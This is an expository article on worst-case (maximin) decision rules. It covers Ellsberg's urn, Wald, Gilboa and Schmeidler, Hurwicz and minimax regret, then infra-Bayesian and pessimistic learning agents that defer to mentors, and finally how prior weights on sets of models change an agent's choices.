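# Worst-case models of nature in robust decision theory and the constraints that limit them

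## The worst-case decision rule and the set of models behind it

Robust decision theory is the study of how to choose when no single probability model deserves full trust. Its best-known rule is maximin expected utility. An agent following this rule starts with a set of models that it is not willing to dismiss, works out the expected utility of each action under the least favourable model in the set, and takes the action for which that figure is highest. Statisticians, economists, operations researchers and learning theorists all use versions of this rule, and many of them describe it as a game in which the agent commits to an action and an imagined opponent called nature then picks the model that does the agent most harm. The result depends heavily on which models nature may pick from. The agent becomes needlessly cautious if the set is too large, and it has no protection if the set leaves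 out the true model.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person can put numerical probabilities on what may happen, from uncertainty, where the person cannot. The second is still called Knightian uncertainty. For a long time it was unclear whether the distinction affected behaviour. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had a probability for every event, even without statistics to support it. People who obey the axioms therefore act as if they never face Knightian uncertainty.

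*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Daniel Ellsberg, 1961) describes a simple case in which many people violate Savage's axioms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball at random, a player makes two choices between bets that pay 100 dollars. The first choice is between a bet on red and a bet on black. The second is between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. People most often choose red in the first and black or yellow in the second. Both times they choose the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

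No assignment of probabilities fits this pair of choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, a player who maximises expected utility and prefers the bet on red must hold that r is greater than b. The same player's preference for black or yellow over red or yellow means that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r. The contradiction holds however much the player values 100 dollars, provided it is worth more than nothing. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same in some event, changing that shared payment should not change the preference between them. Within each pair here, both bets pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and 100 dollars in the second, yet the player's preference switches from red to black.

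Ellsberg put the problem to colleagues, many of them eminent, and gave them time to reconsider, though not in a controlled experiment. Some, such as Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, stuck to the axioms. Others saw the contradiction and kept their choices anyway, including Savage when Ellsberg tested him. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) report in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory* that later experiments have confirmed the pattern. These findings don't prove that the choices are wise, but they show that the choices are not slips that people correct as soon as someone points them out.

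### The rule and its set

The player knows that exactly a third of the balls in the urn are red, so the probability of black, λ, lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − λ. Each value of λ gives one model, meaning a full probabilistic description of how outcomes depend on the agent's actions. In this example the draw does not depend on the bet, so a model is just a distribution over three colours. A policy is a complete plan of action, including what to do after each possible observation. Here it is just a choice of bet. The expected utility of a policy under a model is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in that model.

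Following Ellsberg, give 100 dollars a utility of 6 and no money a utility of 0. The four bets then compare as follows.

| Bet | Expected utility if black has probability λ | Lowest over the set | Highest over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 6λ | 0 | 4 |
| Red or yellow | 6 − 6λ | 2 | 6 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rank the bets by their lowest values and the puzzling choices come out at once. Red beats black by 2 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 4 to 2. (A small minority of people make the opposite choices in both pairs, and a ranking by the highest values would give theirs.)

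In general, let C be the set of models and U(π, m) the expected utility of policy π under model m. The rule is:

**choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all m in C, of U(π, m).**

C is a credal set when it is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means the set includes its own boundary, so a worst member exists. The agent attaches no weights to the members. Requiring C to be convex does not change the worst case. A real urn can hold only a whole number of black balls, from 0 to 60, which gives 61 possible compositions, while the credal set also contains every λ in between. The expected utility of a bet under a weighted average of two compositions is the same weighted average of its expected utilities under each, so it is never below the lower of the two.

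Ellsberg did not recommend the pure rule. He thought that a reasonable person would usually also have a best estimate, such as a third for each colour, and some degree of confidence in it, ρ. That person would score each bet by ρ times its expected utility under the estimate plus (1 − ρ) times its minimum expected utility over the set. With ρ at one quarter, the bets score 2 for red, 0.5 for black, 2.5 for red or yellow and 4 for black or yellow. Every ρ below 1 gives the same order within each pair as the pure rule. The urn choices are therefore evidence that people give some weight to the minimum, but not that they consider nothing else. Ellsberg objected that someone who looked only at the minimum would discard probability judgments for which there is evidence.

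### Worst expected value and worst outcome

Maximin expected utility is easily confused with a cruder rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the urn example, all four bets can pay either nothing or 100 dollars, so someone who compares only worst outcomes has no reason to prefer one bet to another. Ellsberg made this point against the criteria then available for decisions under ignorance, which people who choose red over black are clearly not using.

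The two rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose the player must choose between one dollar for certain and the bet on black or yellow. The bet's worst outcome is nothing, so a player who looks at worst outcomes takes the dollar. Every model in the set gives the bet a two-thirds chance of paying 100 dollars, so a player who follows maximin expected utility takes the bet unless the dollar is worth an extraordinary amount to them. Under this rule, nature chooses the composition of the urn but not which ball is drawn.

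Maximin expected utility reduces to the worst-outcome rule when the set contains every possible distribution, including those that make a single colour certain. If the set contains only one distribution, it reduces to ordinary expected utility. The interesting cases lie in between, where the agent knows enough to exclude some models but not enough to settle on one.

### Nature as a player

The rule is based on a game from John von Neumann's theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player picks an option without knowing the other's pick and may use a mixed strategy, which means picking at random with probabilities the player chooses.

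Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats statistics as a game of this kind. The experimenter knows only that the true distribution of the data belongs to a given class, and chooses a decision function, which fixes in advance what to observe and what to conclude from each possible result. Nature chooses the distribution. One of Wald's examples is a lot of manufactured goods in which an unknown proportion is defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the experimenter accepts or rejects the lot based on a sample. Here a decision function is a sampling plan and an acceptance rule. Its risk is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the cost of inspection, and depends on the true proportion of defectives. Wald's minimax solution is the decision function with the lowest maximum risk. Since a loss is a utility with its sign reversed, this is the maximin rule applied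 to policies that respond to evidence.

Wald saw that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the experimenter wants to keep the risk low but we can hardly suppose that nature wants to make it high. He argued only that, as the experimenter does not know nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature were hostile.

A better reason for not taking nature's hostility literally is that the worst-case model changes with the policy being evaluated, so it cannot be the agent's opinion of how things are. In the urn example, the worst model for the bet on black has no black balls, and the worst model for the bet on red or yellow has sixty black balls. A player who follows the rule uses both figures, though nobody could believe both about the same urn. "Nature" is a name for the minimum in the formula. Ellsberg called the attitude "conservatism, not pessimism", because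 his subject does not expect the worst and only gives it extra weight in choosing. An agent may sometimes face a real opponent, such as an experimenter who fills the urn after hearing the bet. The worst case is then a prediction, but the rule itself does not assume such an opponent.

### The order of the maximum and the minimum

The players in von Neumann's game choose without knowing each other's choices, but in the maximin formula the agent's policy comes first and the minimum is taken for that policy, as though nature had seen it. This difference in timing sometimes matters a good deal.

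Suppose the player must bet on black or yellow, not red. Nature can leave the chosen colour out of the urn, so either bet has a worst case of 0, and the maximum of the minimum is 0. Now suppose nature fills the urn first, in full view. The player will bet on whichever of the two colours is more common, so nature does the most damage by putting in thirty of each, which leaves the player with an expected utility of 2. The minimum of the maximum is therefore 2. The maximum of the minimum is never more than the minimum of the maximum, because the player can do no worse by moving second than by moving first.

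The player can close the gap by tossing a fair coin and betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails. The expected utility is then ½ · 6λ + ½ · 6(2/3 − λ) = 2 for every λ, so the player is guaranteed an expected utility of 2 even though nature moves second. The minimax theorem generalises this to any zero-sum game where each side has finitely many options and both may randomise. In such games, the maximum of the minimum expected utility equals the minimum of the maximum. Von Neumann developed the theory for finite games, and Wald extended it, under technical conditions, to the infinitely many strategies that statistical problems generally need.

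Where the theorem applies, there is a single least favourable model, here the urn with thirty black and thirty yellow balls, and the robust policy maximises expected utility under that model. This can make a worst-case policy much easier to compute and to defend. The agent must still consider the other models, because a policy that is optimal under the least favourable one may not be robust. Against the thirty-thirty urn, an outright bet on black scores 2, the same as the coin, but its worst case over the whole set is 0.

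All of this assumes that nature chooses the composition of the urn before the coin lands. If nature could choose after seeing the toss, it would leave out the colour the coin selected, and the value would fall back to 0.

### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Wald offered statisticians a worst-case criterion, but nobody had yet worked out which preferences are equivalent to following a worst-case rule over a set of distributions, as Savage had done for expected utility. Karni and colleagues recount that David Schmeidler came to the problem by thinking about two coins, one with a long record of landing heads about half the time and one that is untested. By symmetry, a person may judge heads and tails equally likely for both coins and still much prefer to bet on the tested one, a preference that Savage's theory rules out.

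In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler start only from a person's preferences among acts. An act assigns a lottery over prizes to each possible state of the world. Mixing two acts half-and-half gives, in each state, an equal chance of what each act would have given there. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a person who prefers one act to another must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third act.

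The trouble with independence is that a mixture can act as a hedge. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows this with two states of unknown probability and two acts. One act pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. A person with no information may well be indifferent between them. If each act is mixed half and half with the first, the first stays as uncertain as before, while the second becomes a payment of one half in either state. Preferring the second mixture seems sensible, but independence requires the person to remain indifferent. In the urn example, the bets on black and on yellow are the two acts, and the coin toss is the hedge.

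Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced independence with two weaker requirements.

- **Certainty independence.** Mixing must leave a preference intact when the third act is constant, meaning that it gives the same thing in every state. A constant act cannot hedge against anything, so the objection above does not arise.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Someone who does not care whether to bet on black or on yellow should have no objection to letting a coin decide, and may welcome it.

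The worst-case rule satisfies both. Mixing an act half and half with a constant of utility c changes its worst case from v to (v + c)/2. The same change applies to every act, so their order stays the same. The worst case of an average of two acts is never below the average of their worst cases, because the model that is worst for one act need not be worst for the other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the converse, which is harder. They assumed that a person's preferences meet these two requirements and some standard ones: the preferences are complete and transitive, have no sudden jumps, and weakly favour an act that is at least as good as another in every state. Any such preferences can be represented by a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions, with the person weakly preferring one act to another exactly when its minimum expected utility over the set is at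 least as high. The preferences determine the set uniquely unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

That result concerns the shape of preferences. The set is derived from the person's choices, and no axiom ties it to the evidence or to the truth. Gilboa and colleagues addressed part of this problem two decades later. They consider a second, more demanding preference, under which a person ranks one act above another only when every distribution in an evidential set favors it. In the urn example, this preference does not rank the bets on red and black, because the bet on black is worth anything from 0 to 4, depending on the distribution. A person who has to choose anyway needs some other way to decide. If the person's choices follow the second preference wherever it ranks two acts, and otherwise have the maximin form, the set behind them lies inside the evidential set and may be much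 smaller. The two sets coincide only under a further axiom, which Gilboa and colleagues call caution. Under this axiom, the person finds a constant act at least as good as an uncertain one unless every distribution in the evidential set favors the uncertain one. They concede that this is a much more demanding assumption.

### What the rule guarantees

The rule is useful in practice because it guarantees a minimum expected utility if the true model is in the set. Let v be the chosen policy's minimum expected utility over the set. The policy's expected utility under the true model is then at least v, because the true model is one of those over which the minimum was taken. No other available policy has a higher minimum, since the rule chooses the policy that maximizes it.

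The guarantee concerns an expected value. A player who bets on black or yellow has an expected payoff of at least 4 but still receives nothing when the ball is red, which happens a third of the time.

The guarantee also holds only if the true model belongs to the set. Suppose the organiser lied and the urn holds 50 red balls. The bet on black or yellow is then worth 6 × 40/90, or about 2.7, instead of the 4 that the player thought was secure. If all 90 balls are red, it is worth nothing. When the true model lies outside the set, the rule by itself puts no limit on how large the shortfall may be.

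Admitting more models protects an agent against more possibilities, but it can reduce the payoff the agent can guarantee. Adding a model to the set never raises a policy's minimum, and removing one never lowers it. Anything that removes models is a constraint on nature, and constraints can change the agent's decision as well as the guaranteed minimum. For example, the organiser of a different urn might promise from the outset that at least 40 of the 60 balls are black. The worst case for the bet on black is then 6 × 40/90, or about 2.7, against 2 for red, so a player who follows the rule bets on black. If the promise is false and only ten balls are black, that bet is worth about 0.7, and the player would have done better to ignore the promise and bet on red.

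## When the worst case makes an agent too cautious

A choice between two acts shows how much an agent can lose by admitting too many models.

Suppose the world is in either a good state or a bad one. Act A yields 100 units of utility in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while act B yields 1 in both. An agent with no idea which state holds considers every probability of the good state from 0 to 1. A's expected utility is 0 if the bad state is certain, and B's is 1 at every probability, so an agent that follows maximin expected utility chooses B. It would still choose B if A yielded a million units in the good state, because A's worst-case expected utility would still be 0.

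If the agent learns that the good state has a probability of at least q, A's worst case rises to 100q while B's stays at 1, so the agent switches to A once q exceeds 0.01. It can therefore choose A even if it thinks the good state is unlikely, as long as it has grounds for ruling out models that give that state a probability of 0.01 or less. Without those grounds, it chooses B. If the two states are in fact equally likely, A is worth 50 on average, and choosing B gives up 49 units of expected value.

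A still larger set can make the rule useless. Add a third state, a disaster in which every act pays 0, and let the agent admit the model in which the disaster is certain. A and B now have the same worst case, 0, and so does an act that pays 0 in every state. The rule ranks all three equally, although B is better than the last of them in two states and never worse. A cap on the probability of disaster breaks the tie. If that probability is at most 10 percent, B's worst case is 0.9, while the other two acts stay at 0. (Giving the disaster a prior weight also works, as the next section explains.)

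### The classical objections

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the choice between A and B in 1957. The critics they had in mind accept the maximin rule in zero-sum games but see no reason to use it against nature, which gains nothing from the agent's loss. Savage complained that the rule is so pessimistic it can make evidence worthless. The agent in the example would not pay even 0.01 to learn which state holds, since in the bad state it would end up with 0.99 instead of 1. The section on updating returns to this problem.

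In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. He was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people would follow the rule if they had to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane that has a very small chance of crashing. The worst outcome of accepting that job is death, so someone who compares worst outcomes stays in New York.

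This is a good argument against comparing worst outcomes, but a much weaker one against maximin expected utility, because the New Yorker has plenty of evidence about how rarely airliners crash. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 20 and death minus a million, and every admitted model puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million or less. The worst-case expected utility of Chicago is then about 99.9, so under this rule the New Yorker should take the flight. The objection remains strong where the agent has no comparable evidence, as in the choice between A and B until somebody supplies a value for q.

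### Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret

Around 1950 several theorists looked for milder rules that would still need no probabilities. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared various candidates by the axioms they satisfy. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had already put forward one of them that year in notes for the Cowles Commission, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Hurwicz's rule scores each act by

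**α × (its worst case) + (1 − α) × (its best case),**

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic the agent is. At α = 1 this is the maximin rule. In the example, A scores 100(1 − α) and B scores 1, so the agent takes A unless α is 0.99 or more.

That looks like a sensible correction, but it has a cost. The agent no longer has a guarantee, since A may pay nothing, and the guarantee was the main reason for looking at the worst case. Nor does any evidence about the world tell the agent what α should be. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Under complete ignorance, an act that pays 100 in one state out of a thousand and nothing in the rest gets the same score as an act that pays 100 in 999 states and nothing in one. (The maximin rule ties them too.)

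Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, also to soften Wald's pessimism, as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* recounts. An act's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The agent takes the act whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 1, in the bad state, and B's is 99, in the good state, so the agent takes A. It may still end up with nothing, but it will never be more than 1 unit worse off than if it had known the state.

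The problem is that regret depends on which other acts are available. Suppose we add an act C that yields 101 in the bad state and loses 10 in the good one.

| Act | Bad state | Good state | Worst case | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| C | 101 | −10 | −10 | – | 110 |

When C is available, an agent that cannot randomise switches from A to B, even though it would not choose C. Under the maximin rule, adding C does not change how A compares with B, because an act's worst case depends only on its own payoffs.

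Not everyone thinks this is a defect. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational choice under uncertainty should depend on the menu, and illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager that has many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. A life devoted to a particular god is worth 9 if that god exists, −11 if a rival does, and −1 if none does. Hurwicz's rule with α at one half gives any single faith −1 and the secular life −5, so faith ranks higher. But the evidence favours no faith over the others, and a person who picks one of m faiths at random has an expected payoff of −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists. With more than twenty faiths, that is below −10, so the random choice is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that the person should stay secular.

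Minimax regret gives the same recommendation on these payoffs because it depends on which options are on the menu. If the only options are one faith and the secular life, the faith's largest regret is 1 and the secular life's is 19, so the rule favours the faith. Once the rival faiths are available too, each faith's largest regret is 20 while the secular life's stays at 19, so the rule favours the secular life. The added options seem relevant here, since they show how arbitrary it was to pick that one faith. It is harder to make a similar case for C.

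Minimax regret passes another test, bonus invariance, that the maximin rule and Hurwicz's rule both fail. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) include this requirement, which says that the choice should not change if nature adds the same amount to every act's payoff in one state. Regret passes because the bonus cancels out of every difference between payoffs in that state. If we add 99 to both acts' payoffs in the bad state of the original example, A yields 99 or 100 and B yields 100 or 1, so the maximin choice switches from B to A. A defender of maximin can reply that the bonus works as a hedge, like the coin toss in Ellsberg's urn, because it covers exactly the loss that made A dangerous.

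The same bonus helps to explain why minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if the agent's hypotheses may depend on its utility function. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that follow the maximin rule, has pointed out this reduction. In the example, the best available payoff is 1 in the bad state and 100 in the good state. If the hypothesis includes the difference of 99 as a bonus for the bad state, a maximin agent takes A, just as an agent minimising regret does. More generally, one can subtract the best expected utility available under each model from the payoffs under that model. The worst case is then the largest regret with its sign reversed. But a hypothesis adjusted in this way no longer describes only the world. The adjustments change whenever the agent's goals or options change, so the agent's choice is still sensitive to C,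 now through the hypothesis.

### Two experiments with bandits

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution in two bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and collects a reward. Regret here means how much less reward the learner collects than someone who knew the true environment and followed the best policy.

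In the first problem, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets both chances before every round. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 a round below that of the better arm (when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4), whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can fall 0.5 short (when they are 0.3 and 0.8). Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of extreme values for the two chances, and some of these agents pull the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

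The infra-Bayesian agent does not switch even if the first arm keeps giving more reward. Over 10,000 rounds in which the chances happen to stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it forgoes about 3,000 units of reward. Aryal and colleagues call this correct behaviour, because the mechanism could be keeping the first arm's reward high only until the agent picks it. They are right under their assumptions, because past rounds rule out nothing about the next one. If the agent knew that the chances stay fixed, a long record would rule out many models and could justify a switch. The refusal to switch therefore comes from the set of models, and whether it is wise depends on whether anything in the environment could actually lower an arm's reward in response to the agent's choice.

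The second problem allows some learning. One arm pays off with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether its world is risky, so it plans for the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

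| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which makes the misinformed Bayesian explore more, hardly helps and leaves it with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. In mostly safe worlds, however, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

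The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. On that reading, a pull of the trap adds 9.6 to regret on average, and a pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 then means it spent 99 of its 100 rounds on the worse arm. It had worked out which arm was better but avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

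A little more knowledge would have changed the agent's decision. If a fraction r of worlds is risky, a pull of the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10r on average, against 0.3 for the other arm, so avoiding the better arm makes sense only when r is above 0.04. If the agent could rule out any r above 0.01, the better arm would be worth at least 0.6 on average, and the agent would pull it. As in the choice between A and B, a small constraint reverses the decision, and the danger is that the constraint may be false. If 99 percent of worlds were in fact risky, the agent would walk into the trap like the misinformed Bayesian.

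*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a method that searches a learned simulator for damaging disturbances and uses constraints to keep them plausible. The constraints are only proxies for plausibility, so the resulting set of disturbances can still be overly conservative and can also miss outcomes that are both plausible and critical.

### Caution as a goal

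Sometimes a designer wants an agent that avoids anything new. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because exploring may lock the agent into low reward and refusing to explore may mean missing the high reward. The agent needs an outside source of knowledge, such as a mentor who already knows a safe action.

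*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with the maximin rule. Cohen and Hutter had reason to avoid the most extreme form of pessimism, which they report Chris Gaskett found more harmful than helpful in tests in 2003. Their agent starts with a prior over a countable collection of models of its environment and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across these models. If the four most probable models have weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.04, an agent with β at 0.8 keeps two of them and an agent with β at 0.9 keeps three. Unlike the set in the first bandit problem, this set responds to evidence. In the long run, the predictions of all the models the agent keeps converge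 on what will actually happen under its own policy.

A pessimistic agent does not explore, so without the mentor it would never find out that some unfamiliar action is good. At each step the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that environment. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers to the mentor whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0, which is the tie described at the start of this section.

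Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives ½, and the agent learns to favour the first.

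Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes its first occurrence approaches 1 as β approaches 1, though the mentor still might cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses one altered model, which matches the true environment until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Since the altered model and the true one make the same predictions until the event, no evidence before then can lower the probability of one relative to the other. If β is high enough, the altered model stays in the set, and any policy that would cause the event at once has a worst case of 0. The agent then picks another policy or calls the mentor.

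The required β depends on the prior. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the altered model's prior weight. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the altered one with 0.001, β must be at least 0.99995 to keep this bound at or below 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true model and ease this requirement. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the method is tractable only when the collection of models is very simple.

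Later work applied the same idea to imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the learner deliberately underestimates how likely the person it imitates is to take each action, using the lowest probability given by any still-plausible model of that person. If one model gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the learner uses 0.4 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this learner to restrain a second agent that seeks reward. If the true model is in the set, an action that the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and the second agent may not take it either. But when the models disagree completely, no action is left and the agent can only ask. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024)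 uses a similar set of plausible theories to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm.

How often an agent must ask for help depends on what it can learn about the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking can fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this result to agents that must also earn reward, provided they can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones.

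Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution without taking a minimum over models. Their agent maximises ordinary expected utility, but it believes that rewards can fall as low as a large negative number −L, when they actually lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops too low. The agent can learn from several mentors, and the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best of them grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the total number of steps. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate. The safety bound is also tighter, because it does not depend on the true environment's complexity.

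Neither agent distinguishes good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent will not achieve an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has, however beneficial. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can first establish that those mentors are safe.

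## Putting prior weights on worst-case hypotheses

If an agent admits a model in which disaster is certain, all its policies can have the same worst case, as happened in the last section when a third state was added to the choice between acts A and B. Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid this by using several sets of models instead of one. They score a policy by its worst case in each set, then average the scores using prior weights.

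### An average of worst cases

Each of these sets is a worst-case hypothesis. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described such a set as a property that the world might have. Suppose an agent observes an endless string of bits, and one of its hypotheses is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The set then contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are all 0, whatever happens to the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian could average over the set, but the average is a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits too. Kosoy objects that an agent can only compute with fairly simple distributions, while the real odd bits may follow no computable pattern.

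Let C₁ to Cₙ be the sets, with prior weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

**w₁ · (minimum of U(π, m) over C₁) + … + wₙ · (minimum of U(π, m) over Cₙ).**

Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. The alternative, which they call a Knightian mixture, pools all the models into one set and takes a single minimum. The pooled minimum is the lowest of the n separate minima, so the weighted score is never below it.

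The two can recommend different acts. Suppose again that A yields 100 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while B yields 1 in both. The agent gives a weight of 10 percent to a "favourable" hypothesis, under which the good state has a probability of at least one half. It also has an "open" hypothesis, under which that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Act | Worst case, favourable | Worst case, open | Pooled minimum | Weighted score |
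|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling leads to B and weighting leads to A. In fact, any weight above 2 percent on the favourable hypothesis is enough for A.

Kosoy pointed out an equivalent way to calculate the weighted score. It takes one model from each set, averages them using the prior weights, and collects every average that can arise this way. Applying the ordinary maximin rule to this combined set gives the same scores, because nature can minimise each term of the sum separately. In the example, the combined set contains every probability of the good state from 0.05 to 1. The prior weight of 10 percent therefore has the same effect as requiring the good state to have a probability of at least 0.05. Prior weights constrain nature, which can choose any model within each set but cannot move weight from one set to another.

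An agent with no grounds for weighting the models may seem to have none for weighting sets of them either. Kosoy's reply to a similar question was that much of the theory doesn't need the weights, since its main performance bounds cover each hypothesis separately, and that an agent can also be uncertain about the weights. If the agent in the example knows only that the favourable hypothesis deserves a weight between 3 and 20 percent, A's worst score is 1.5 and A still wins. If it knows nothing about the weights, nature can put all the weight on whichever hypothesis is worst for the policy, and the result is the pooled minimum again.

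At the other extreme, when every set contains a single model, the weighted score is ordinary Bayesian expected utility. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four bandit problems, where an infra-Bayesian agent of this kind behaved identically to a Bayesian one. An agent can also mix the two methods, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in the trap experiment. Weights make an agent less cautious, and they can be wrong. If the agent in the trap experiment had given risky worlds a weight of 1 percent instead of pooling them with the safe ones, it would have done as badly as the misinformed Bayesian.

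### Hypotheses that drop out

Suppose one hypothesis, with weight w₀, gives every policy the same score k. The total score of a policy π is then w₀k + R(π), where R(π) is the contribution of all the other hypotheses. For any two policies π and π′, the difference between their total scores is

**(w₀k + R(π)) − (w₀k + R(π′)) = R(π) − R(π′).**

The term w₀k cancels, so the agent ranks its policies as if it had ruled that hypothesis out and scaled up the other weights to add to 1. This holds whether k stands for certain doom or certain bliss, provided k is finite and some other hypothesis has positive weight. Under pooling, bliss still has no effect because it is never the lowest score, but doom makes all policies tie because it is the lowest score for every one of them.

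A hypothesis can have no effect on the agent's choice of policy even if its set contains many models in which the agent does well. One student of the theory imagined a game in which the only known rule is that the board must always show a legal chess position. Whatever the agent does, the next position may be one in which it is checkmated. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, so the hypothesis gives no reason to choose one over another. The same is true of the hypothesis that anything at all may happen.

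Putting prior weights on worst-case hypotheses addresses a common complaint about worst-case reasoning. The complaint is that the worst case for anyone is a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody chooses a policy by how well it does then. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent also has hypotheses that cap the probability of a stroke, and that it can learn to rely on them. Until it does, a stroke that happens whatever the agent does adds the same constant to every policy's score, so it doesn't change which policy scores best.

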